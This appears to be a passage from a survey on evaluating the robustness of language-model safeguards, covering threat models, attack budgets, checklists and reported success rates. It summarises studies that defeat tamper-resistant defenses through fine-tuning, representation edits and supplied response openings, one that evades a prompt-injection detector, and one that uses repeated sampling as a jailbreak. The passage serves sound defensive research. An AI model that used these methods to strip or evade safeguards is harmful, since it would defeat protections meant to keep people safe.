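| Attacker | Goals, knowledge and capabilities; attacker knows the defense | Only prompts that a user could really send | Separate fields for goal, access and capabilities |
| Attacks fitted to the defense | Essential | Objectives closer to real success than a fixed opening phrase | Field for whether the defender knows the attack |
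| Budget | Curve of success against budget | Equal budgets or equal success rates | Fields for queries, tokens, computation, time and money |
| Repeated attempts | Several random starting points | One attempt separated from many | Logged number of queries |
| Test data | No separate item | Full datasets, with uncertainty | Fixed identifiers for each request |
| Judge | No item | Several judges and a check by hand | Recorded with every result |
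| Cost to harmless use | Accuracy without attack | Refusals of harmless requests | Logged utility scores |
| Release | Code and the exact model tested | Description or code for the judge | Toolkit and evaluation records |
| Changed weights | Outside the scope | Outside the definition of robustness | Outside the experiments |

As the last row shows, all three are of limited use for claims of durable safety. Hong and colleagues come closest, since their highest level of access includes the weights and their budget covers computation. But they describe malicious fine-tuning as a separate threat, which their experiments do not test. A form for tampering would also need entries for the attacker's training data, the number of updates, the learning rates and schedules tried, the number of random seeds, the model's usefulness after the attack, and the result of the same attack on an undefended model.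 Most of these mattered in the retests of RepNoise and TAR.

### How often authors comply

The evidence on compliance comes from forms about general reproducibility, not attacks. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed 10,405 anonymous forms from four natural language processing (NLP) conferences held in 2020 and 2021. The form had 19 items, such as the number of training runs, the range of each hyperparameter and a link to the code. To submit a paper, authors had to answer yes, no or not applicable, but they were free to answer no. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

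Authors answered yes 62.7% of the time. On average, 45.9% said that they linked to their code. Magnusson and colleagues compare this with figures from the 2019 reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors there claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when counting only submissions where at least one reviewer had checked. Nearly three in ten of the claims therefore lacked confirmation, although a reviewer can check this item with one click. If NLP authors overstated to the same degree, the true rate in the 2020 and 2021 data would be about 33%.

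Magnusson and colleagues compared authors' answers on the form with a manual check of papers from before the form existed. They found signs that reporting of computing costs, validation results, summary statistics and hyperparameters increased, after which it may have stagnated. The comparison probably overstates the form's effect, because the earlier figures come from people who read the papers and the later ones from authors' self-reports. Self-reports far exceeded checked reports at NeurIPS, so part of the increase could come from authors answering yes for items their papers don't report.

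More encouragingly, 74.4% of accepted papers in the NeurIPS programme linked to code in their final versions, compared with the 38.8% claimed at submission. Some of this gap must come from comparing accepted papers with all submissions, and some authors add code only after acceptance whether or not a form asks for it. But reviewers found the code helpful in 1,315 reviews.

Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. When papers were grouped by their number of yes answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups. But papers whose authors answered yes to every item did worse than the trend predicted at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were inaccurate. Because the form was mandatory, giving the same answer to every item was the closest authors could come to skipping it. The low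 acceptance rate of these papers suggests that reviewers were judging the papers themselves rather than the forms.

Authors lost little by honestly answering no. A yes was associated with an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above average, and a no with a rate 0.7 points below. Reviewers rated papers with a link to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but they accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate. They even accepted 28.9% of the papers that presented new data but neither shared the data nor described how it was collected.

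These are correlations, and better papers may have more to report. The study also measured only what authors said they had included and how reproducible reviewers thought the work was. For durable safety, it matters more whether anyone repeated an experiment and got the same result, which the study did not measure.

### Three completed forms

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) now publishes completed checklists. For its 2026 conference it used a shortened version, with questions on limitations, risks, data, hyperparameters, statistics, human annotators and AI assistance. None of the questions covers the attacker's access, knowledge or budget, or the accuracy of the judge, although papers on attacks require the same form.

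In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues tested attacks on language models protected by filters, using 417 harmful and 417 harmless requests. They answered no to the checklist question about whether they reported error bars or other summary statistics. They had run each combination of attack, filter and model once, and explained that the evaluation was deterministic given fixed model outputs and filter predictions.

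This answer is useful because a reader can examine it. It covers only the last step, since a different run of the attack or the model could produce different outputs. The RepNoise code was also deterministic, which hid how much its results varied. The choice of requests adds uncertainty that repeating a deterministic run can't reveal. With 417 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of about five percentage points either way. A reviewer would therefore know which further runs to ask for, though none of this shows that the paper's conclusions are wrong.

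In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues answered yes to the same question and gave only a section title, "Experimental Settings". The question asks both whether the authors report statistics and whether they make clear if a figure is a maximum, a mean or a single run, so the reader has to check that section to learn whether the paper does either. They marked no on another item, which asks whether the authors included information about their use of AI assistants, but then wrote that they had used assistants for programming and for refining the text. Perhaps they meant that the paper itself lacks this information, but anyone who counted only the marks would miss the disclosure.

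An older paper used a checklist that does ask about the attacker. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers alongside a second network that generates attacks, and reported in an appendix that they had verified every item on the 2019 checklist. For "state a precise threat model", they wrote that their system had no detector of adversarial inputs, no component for removing noise and no hidden gradients, and that the model had no awareness of the attack mechanism. This answer describes only the defense and omits the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which the item asks for.

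Their list omits the item on releasing code and trained models, though they promise on the first page to release the code after acceptance. The checklist warns against testing only with attacks used in training. They answered that they used different evaluation criteria for all models, which doesn't establish whether they tested with other attacks. They cited a graph as evidence that the attack had converged but didn't say how many steps it took. The number of steps matters because, in their results table, one model kept 51.2% accuracy on attacked images after 20 steps of a standard attack but only 47.7% after 100.

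The body of the paper describes the experiments better than its completed checklist does. The experimental section gives the attacker full access to the model and states exactly how far each pixel may change. The researchers also say they repeated each evaluation with five random seeds and reported the worst result, a precaution missing from the original tests of RepNoise and TAR. In the checklist, they overstated what they had done on some items and left out some of their best evidence.

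### Box-ticking and the visible "no"

This record gives critics of checklists a good deal of support. Authors who want to publish have a reason to answer yes, and at NeurIPS many of the yes answers about code turned out to be wrong when checked. Jiang and colleagues could claim full compliance while answering a different question from the one on the list. A completed checklist may even do harm if readers take it as a sign that the defense was properly tested. Carlini and colleagues foresaw this when they wrote that following their list blindly was likely to be counterproductive.

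The reply is that a checklist makes omissions visible. Without the question on statistics, Xin and colleagues could have left out that they used single runs, and readers would have had to infer it from the missing error bars. The NLP data give this argument some support. Many authors did answer no, and reviewers penalized them only slightly for their honesty. Most reviewers also called the checklist useful.

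But the small penalty also weakens the reply. If reviewers accept papers with and without code at nearly the same rate, authors have little reason to do better, although reviewers still learn from the form. Reviewers can also see a "no" only for questions that are on the form, so an author can answer every question on the 2026 ACL form honestly and never mention that an attack had only ten training updates.

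On balance, the evidence supports using checklists to find omissions, but gives little support for treating a completed checklist as evidence of safety. It also suggests that checklists should ask for values where possible, because yes-or-no questions are easier to answer carelessly. Asking for "Number of random seeds, and the worst result among them" would have exposed the problem with RepNoise, whereas "Did you report descriptive statistics?" might have been answered yes in good faith. Publishing the answers lets later researchers check them. Magnusson and colleagues recommend letting authors submit code and appendices a week after the paper, so that the deadline, at least, is no longer a reason to omit them.

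Following a checklist does not replace testing by someone else. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten that proposed them. They thought re-evaluations would still be worth doing even if every author followed their whole checklist.

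## Stating access to the model and knowledge of the defense

A threat model needs separate entries for what attackers can do to a model and what they know about its defense, because the two vary independently. Someone who has read every detail of a published defense may only have access to the model through a chat window, while someone who has downloaded the model may not know it has a defense. Many papers combine both entries into a single label, usually "white-box", so readers can't tell which attacks the defense should withstand.

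### Four levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can do | Possible changes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text queries | Send prompts and read the answers | None |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model rates each possible next token | None |
| Fine-tuning interface | Send training examples to the provider and query the resulting model | Whatever the provider's training procedure allows |
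| Full weights | Run, read and alter a private copy | Any |

Output probabilities help an attacker search for a prompt that works because they show how close a failed attempt came, even though they don't let the attacker change the model. For example, Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers need many more queries when the attacker sees only the final label than when the attacker also sees the classifier's confidence.

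With a fine-tuning interface, the provider keeps the weights, chooses the training objective and can screen the data, but this doesn't guarantee safety. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. Where a provider screens the data, attackers have to disguise it, for instance by mixing a little harmful material into a harmless dataset. *TamperBench* includes several attacks first designed for this covert setting, but runs them on purely harmful data, since an attacker who holds the weights doesn't have to get past a provider's screening. Two papers can therefore report an attack under the same name but have run it under quite different conditions.

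Access to the full weights includes every lower level of access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, anyone who has the weights can compute the output probabilities, and anyone who has those can also query the model. Neither of the two middle levels, fine-tuning and output probabilities, includes the other, because a provider may offer either one alone. A threat model should therefore list both.

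The levels also leave some cases unclear. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an arrangement in which outsiders may run any process they like on a model but can't copy its weights. They can do nearly everything that someone who has downloaded the model can, but the host can end the session. Some text interfaces, but not all, let the user write the opening words of the model's response, which an attacker with a private copy can always do.

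### What "white-box" leaves open

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner complained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that researchers often used the same term, whether "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" or "no-box", for slightly different threat models. Papers still use these terms inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) class output probabilities as grey-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of how an auditor can identify poisoned tasks in a fine-tuned model, class them as black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* classes fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access* classes it as grey-box.

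For claims of durable safety, the meaning of "white-box" matters most, and it varies widely.

| Source | What "white-box" access includes |
|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Knowing the architecture, weights and defense, but not the random choices made in a particular run |
| Nasr and colleagues | Reading the weights and internal states, and computing gradients |
| *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* | Reading weights and internal states, computing gradients, and fine-tuning |
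| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on harmful examples, with a free choice of settings such as the learning rate |
| *TamperBench* | Changing the weights or internal representations by any method |

The definitions in the first two rows don't mention changing the model, which makes sense for research on adversarial inputs. Even when a paper clearly lets the attacker change the model, "white-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker may use low-rank adaptation, prune the model by deleting weights, edit its internal representations or write the opening of its responses. How well a defense holds up can depend heavily on one of these details, as TAR's weakness to low-rank adaptation shows.

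Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This is right if the evaluation covers everything a white-box attacker could do. The implication doesn't hold if the tester had full access but used it only for fine-tuning, because a model can resist fine-tuning and still be vulnerable to a method that needs less access.

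Athalye and colleagues listed what an attacker might have: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random choices made at test time (or only their distribution), and, if the weights are secret, query access that returns either probabilities or only the top answer. For an open-weight model, the list also needs to include the changes the attacker may make to the model.

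### Defenses tested only against fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 show what can happen when that item is missing. Both used attacks without fine-tuning against safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

Kuo and colleagues tested two defenses, a version of TAR that protects refusals and SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. Among other terms, SEAM minimizes

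$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \mathrm{sim}\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is lowest when two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's update that improves the model on harmful examples should then make it worse at everything else. But this trap works only on someone who follows the harmful gradient.

Kuo and colleagues used two well-known attacks that don't use gradients. One edits the model's internal representations, and the other supplies the opening of its response. They tested both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no added defense, with SEAM, and with TAR, using three standard sets of harmful requests and a language model as judge. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

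| Requests | Added defense | No attack | Supplied opening | Representation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

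The conference abstract of this work, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the top of the range quoted earlier as 97% instead of 96%. The low end, 16%, comes from a smaller model with TAR. The table shows one clear exception to the starting rate of "under 10%", a model with TAR that answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack.

Supplying an opening had little effect on these 8-billion-parameter models, so the representation edit accounts for most of the damage. The edit's effect on usefulness depended on the defense and the test. With the same edit applied to every input, MMLU scores barely changed, from 63.0% to 61.5% for the SEAM model and from 47.4% to 48.4% for the TAR model. On an instruction-following test, the SEAM model's score rose from 31.3 to 35.1, but the TAR model's fell from 28.9 to 21.6.

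The figures need some caution. Kuo and colleagues trained both defenses themselves, with different settings from the original teams. For example, they trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 updates, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 for the refusal version. The results are therefore evidence about the methods more than about the published models. Kuo and colleagues also tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion-parameter models and counted a request as answered if any version succeeded. When they instead chose one version in advance, using separate requests, the ASR against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. The paper also gives conflicting ASRs for TAR on HarmBench, with 33% in the table of main results and 77% in another table that describes the same search.

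None of this changes the poor result for SEAM, whose figures are close to those of the undefended model on all three sets. TAR did better. On BeaverTails it held the edit to 26%, compared with 85% for the undefended model, although its designers had not trained it against this attack.

The other study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The attacks again used prompts, supplied openings and representation edits, and they substantially increased harmful responses. The study recommends testing models at the prompt, representation and weight levels before release.

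A defense that succeeds at one level may also do nothing at another. In a further experiment, Kuo and colleagues trained a model specifically against the representation edit. This lowered the edit's ASR on BeaverTails from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time, as before.

### Whether these results refute the original claims

Carlini and colleagues say that researchers who attack a defense should stay within the threat model its authors stated. An attack from outside it may be important and useful research, but it "is not a break of the defense", because the authors never claimed to stop it. Athalye and colleagues did this when they retested nine image defenses. They defeated six completely and one partly within the original threat models, so they could say that those papers' claims were wrong, not just too narrow.

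Under this rule, the supplied openings fall outside TAR's claim, because Tamirisa and colleagues write that they "focus solely on fine-tuning adversaries" and exclude attacks through the input. The representation edit is harder to classify, because their threat model gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights and defines tampering as any attack that directly modifies them. Kuo and colleagues made their edit permanently in the weights, so it is tampering by that definition, but it isn't fine-tuning. The restriction to fine-tuning should probably take precedence, because Tamirisa and colleagues repeat it in their analysis and claim in the abstract only that the safeguard survives hundreds of fine-tuning steps. If so, the 2026 results don't refute TAR's claim, though a reader who stopped at "unrestricted access" could reasonably think they did.

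SEAM's formal threat model is clearer. It defines the attack as supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model to reproduce harmful answers, so it excludes both of the attacks that need fewer resources. But Wang and colleagues also write that SEAM creates a "no-win situation for adversaries". If "adversaries" means anyone who has the weights, the new results are strong evidence against that claim. They don't affect the narrower claim that SEAM resists harmful fine-tuning.

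Kuo and colleagues argue instead that both attacks lie within the open-weight threat model that these defenses target. They are right about the situation the defenses were built for, since anyone who can fine-tune a downloaded model can also edit it or write the start of its answers. Their argument is less convincing when applied to the threat model the defenders wrote down.

Their complaint is better stated as an objection to the choice of threat model. Under the 2019 checklist, the threat model of a security defense should realistically describe some adversary. Someone who would run hundreds of fine-tuning steps but never try a less demanding method that needs no training is not a realistic adversary. On this view, TAR's and SEAM's measurements against fine-tuning may still be correct. The practical conclusion for a developer deciding whether to release a model is much the same, because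 attackers will not limit themselves to the methods a paper covers.

The rule lets authors escape refutation by narrowing their claims, but only if they do so openly. "Resistance to supervised fine-tuning" is a narrower claim than "tamper-resistant safeguards", and a reader can see the difference from a paper's title.

### Knowledge and secrecy

The standard assumption in machine learning is that the attacker understands the whole defense. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle for ciphers in 1883, and cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret.

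Carlini and colleagues reject the opposite assumption, that the attacker doesn't know a defense exists. They regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner once used this setting, but only to show that certain defenses failed even there. They later regretted not saying so explicitly and discourage other researchers from citing that work to support the setting.

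Keeping a secret is still legitimate if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each input can meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A defense can meet the conditions for keeping a secret and still be weak. One of the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues retested randomly altered each picture before classifying it. Its designers attributed much of its strength to the attacker's ignorance of the random choices, and reported over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues knew how the defense generated the choices but not the choices themselves. They still reduced the accuracy to 0%, using techniques that included averaging over many possible draws.

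For an open-weight model, both conditions fail. A secret can't be replaced in existing copies, and attackers can inspect it directly because the download contains everything the model needs to run. Fresh randomness doesn't help either, because the attacker runs the software and can fix the random numbers or switch off the step that uses them.

A developer could instead publish the weights and hide the training method, which might slow some attackers down. But the method is hard to replace, since changing it means retraining the model, and an attacker can learn a lot by watching how the model responds to fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues attacked TAR, the important clue was a jump in the loss early in fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights could have seen. If a defense is published in a paper with its code, the method is already public.

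Nasr and colleagues directly compared attacks made with and without knowledge of the defense. Their target was MELON, which detects *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email). MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as caused by hidden instructions. The design depends partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

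With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, an automated search with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. When the researchers gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it succeeded in 95%. Most of MELON's limited protection therefore depended on secrecy, since full knowledge cut the share of failed attacks from 24% to 5%.

This comparison covers one detector on one hosted model, where a secret has some chance of being kept. The effect may be much larger or smaller for tampering. The comparison shows why authors should report what the attack actually used as well as what the threat model allowed. A paper can grant the attacker full knowledge and then run only standard attacks with default settings, which don't use that knowledge.

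### A vague entry made precise

In SEAM's threat model, for example, Wang and colleagues write that the adversary has "white-box access to the target model", and explain that this lets the adversary set the learning rate and optimizer. They correctly present the adversary as stronger in this respect than the one in earlier work, which assumed an attacker using a fine-tuning interface. But the statement doesn't specify how else the adversary can use the weights, or what the adversary knows about SEAM.

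The table shows how the entry might look if it followed the paper's formal definition and experiments. The exclusions are inferred from that definition, since the threat model doesn't list any.

| Entry | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker downloads the defended weights and runs them without supervision |
| Changes covered | Supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, either of the model's own weights or through low-rank adapters, with learning rate and optimizer chosen by the attacker |
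| Changes not covered | Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, pruning, quantization, merging, edits to internal representations |
| Inputs not covered | Adversarial prompts, supplied response openings |
| Attacker's data | Drawn from the same public collection as the defense's training data, with no shared examples |
| Knowledge allowed | The method, the code and the public datasets used in training |
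| Knowledge used | Each attack designed specifically against SEAM, or "none" |

This version lists the 2026 attacks among those the claim doesn't cover, so nobody would need to argue about whether they broke it. A developer would also see at once that some excluded methods need fewer resources than the attacks SEAM was built to stop.

A list of exclusions can't name every future attack, so authors also need to say whether their claim covers attacks that the entry doesn't mention. For open-weight models, it is safer to treat them as covered, so that a successful new attack would refute the claim unless the authors had excluded it beforehand. Authors who find this too demanding can limit the claim to the attacks they list, provided they state the same limit in the title and abstract.

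## Stating the attack budget

A threat model that lists the permitted attacks still has to specify how much of each one the attacker may use. This attack budget has at least eight parts, and an attacker who is short of one may have plenty of another. Most papers on tampering treat a single number, usually a count of training steps, as the whole budget.

| Quantity | What it counts | What the bare number leaves out |
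|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Updates to the weights | The size of each update and the data behind it |
| Examples or tokens | Text the attacker trains on | Repeated passes over the same text, and the cost of obtaining it |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations | Data, skill and, often, the failed runs |
| Queries | Calls to the model | How much each answer reveals |
| Attempts per request | Tries at one harmful request | Whether the first try counts or the best |
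| Random seeds | Repeats of the same training run | Whether the paper gives the best run or the average |
| Configurations searched | Attack settings tried | Whether anyone tuned them on the defended model |
| Human hours | Work on designing and fixing the attack | How skilled the people were |

Some of these quantities multiply. Suppose a defense claims to withstand 1,000 steps. An attacker who tries 40 configurations, the size of one search in TamperBench, with five seeds each can run 200,000 steps in total without exceeding that limit in any single run, because each run starts from a fresh copy of the model. Authors therefore need to state both the length of a run and the number of runs.

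Human hours are the hardest part to measure. The improved attack on TAR, for example, used about as much computation as the original, but Qi and colleagues first had to work out why the original sometimes failed.

### Why a step count is not enough

The effect of a training step depends on the learning rate, the data and the batch size, which is the number of examples that contribute to each update. In the simplest form of training, one step at a given learning rate moves the weights about as far as ten steps at a tenth of that rate, provided the gradient hardly changes between steps. A claim that a model resists 1,000 steps could therefore refer to a large change to the model or a very small one.

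Two of the original attacks on TAR illustrate the effect of batch size. Qi and colleagues list both as running for 1,000 steps on the same data at the same learning rate, but one used 32 examples per step and the other used 64, so the second was a larger attack that used twice as much text. In the TAR team's own tests, only the larger attack recovered any of the hazardous knowledge, though luck may explain some of that difference, since both attacks succeeded in reruns.

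O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the study that produced the models trained on filtered biology data, collected the budgets of ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to recover dangerous biological knowledge. One of these, by Łucki and colleagues, ran up to 3,000 steps with a single example per step, so the model processed about 3,000 examples. The TAR paper's entry is 500 steps with up to 128 examples each, or as many as 64,000. The first attack is six times as large if we count steps, but only about a twentieth as large if we count examples processed. (O'Brien and colleagues list the largest value of each quantity separately, so these products are upper limits.)

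The same arithmetic applies to their own result. They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues, but with 16 examples per step instead of 64. That comes to 160,000 examples, only about 2.5 times as many. Their attack is still the largest on the list in both steps and examples.

The content of the fine-tuning examples also matters. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which it strongly affected how well an attack worked. A budget of 1,000 examples means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker chose them carefully or took whatever was available.

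### Repeated attempts

If an attack fails once, the attacker can try again. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that $1-p$ is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If an attack works on 2% of attempts ($p = 0.02$), the chance that all 50 attempts fail ($k = 50$) is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt and 95% at the 149th. The same model could therefore be described as almost safe in a paper that allows one attempt and as badly broken in a paper that allows 50.

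The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. A model that always picks the likeliest next token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating an attempt 50 times is no more likely to succeed than making it once. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can end the series early by suspending an account after several suspicious requests, but nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model.

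A more common mistake is to put an average success rate into the formula. Requests differ in difficulty, so each has its own $p$. The table shows three imaginary models, each with an average ASR of 2% on a single attempt.

| Imaginary model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One request in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
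| One request in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Authors can calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the average one-attempt success rate only if every request has the same rate. If the rates differ, the result is too high, so authors have to run the repeated attempts or record a separate success rate for each request.

The formula also applies to random seeds in fine-tuning. If an attack breaks a defense in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, while one who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. Five straight failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they would still happen about 5% of the time if the attack worked in 45% of runs. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 straight failures, and few researchers can afford that many runs on a large model.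 An attacker, though, needs only one successful run, because the resulting weights will keep answering harmful requests.

### Success rates collected under different rules

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare ASRs that estimate different things. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment might look better, but we would reject the comparison however many patients took part.

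Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Their new method, which varied the settings the model uses to choose its words, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. GCG, an established method that searches automatically for text to add to a request, had an ASR of 31%. But for each request, the new method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG took 500 steps to improve its added text and then produced a single response.

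The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% how often a single response does. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the texts from 392 of its 500 steps.

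They also tested whether the settings themselves had made the model less safe. They drew 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings, from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, while the ASR for the best of 49 rose substantially as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

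In a third experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack, and drew 50 responses to each at a very random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on this model, counting the best of about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition may explain much of the attacks' apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-many ASR show that the attack beats plain resampling with the same number of tries.

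Best-of-many is still usually the better measure for a worst-case claim, because someone with a downloaded model can easily draw 392 responses. This assumes the attacker can tell which responses succeeded. The problem is comparing attacks or models that were given different numbers of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't cover attacks on weights, which they say need a different setup, but the same problem arises there. If one paper reports the worst of five fine-tuning runs and another reports a single run, the second defense may look stronger only because it faced fewer runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) builds on their argument and examines how procedural choices, including the number of attempts, can change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark.

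Readers often can't tell which rule a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct the figures afterwards either, unless the authors logged the result of every attempt. With such a log, readers could recompute the ASR for any number of tries up to the number the authors ran.

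### Claimed budgets and retested ones

Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between what the builders of defenses report and what other researchers find. Papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test these defenses, the best withstand only several hundred steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens.

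This comparison mixes steps with examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps is 19,200 examples, so a defense could fit both descriptions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in units, but some remains when the units match. TAR cut its own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds, and RepNoise often failed in reruns with the same data and the same number of updates. In these two cases at least, the original tests overstated how much the defense could withstand.

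### Two declared budgets

*Deep Ignorance* and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, both published in 2025, state their attack budgets in almost opposite ways. In the second paper, OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before the company released it.

| Entry | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
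|---|---|---|
| Aim | Test whether a safeguard resists attack | Estimate the most capable model an attacker could make |
| Training | 10,000 steps, 16 examples per step, 305 million tokens | Reinforcement learning, with no count of steps or examples |
| Compute | About 17 hours on two H200 chips | Seven figures in US dollars, given as an example |
| Data | 24,453 documents from a research dataset | Public, internal and synthetic datasets |
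| Runs | Four | Several methods, with no total |
| Skill | Not specified | Technical experts with strong training infrastructure, but unable to build such a model from scratch |

Assuming a chip rents for around $3 an hour, though prices vary, the 34 chip-hours in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $100. OpenAI's figure of a million dollars is 10,000 times as much, but it describes the attacker the researchers had in mind, and they don't say what they spent.

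Anyone with two suitable chips could repeat the attack in *Deep Ignorance* and check the result, but a government or a large criminal group could easily exceed its budget. The OpenAI budget is closer to what such an attacker could spend, but nobody outside the company can reproduce the attack from its description. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave the OpenAI study out of their comparison because it didn't report the number of examples, batch size or number of steps. Wallace and colleagues plot a biology score over the course of training, but their caption describes the horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps.

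A large budget doesn't guarantee that the attack reached the maximum, either. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with mild tuning and raised several biology scores, but their tuned OpenAI model still scored below the company's closed model, o3, on most tests. They caution that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get further with the same budget.

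### Counting total compute

Different attacks can be compared by measuring them in the same unit. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out. Its threat model limited both the total FLOPs an attacker could use on a prompt and how far the prompt could depart from ordinary text.

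FLOPs have an advantage over running time as a measure of the attack budget, because a faster machine does more computation in the same minute. In one study, researchers tested an attack that normally stops after one minute, so its strength depends on the hardware. They replaced that rule and allowed the attack more computation.

Counting compute also helps to interpret differences in success. In a later version of the paper, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an attack based on random search had an average ASR of 82% over ten models, compared with 13% for one in which a language model rewrites the request. Random search also used the least compute of the attacks compared, so extra compute does not explain its higher ASR.

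The later version no longer sets a fixed limit on compute. Its formal definition restricts only the text, and Boreiko and colleagues report the FLOPs alongside each result. This seems better, because any limit would be somewhat arbitrary and readers who know the FLOPs can apply their own. Boreiko and colleagues also warn against defenses that make attacks slow to run, since these can look robust only because testers lack the resources for a proper attack.

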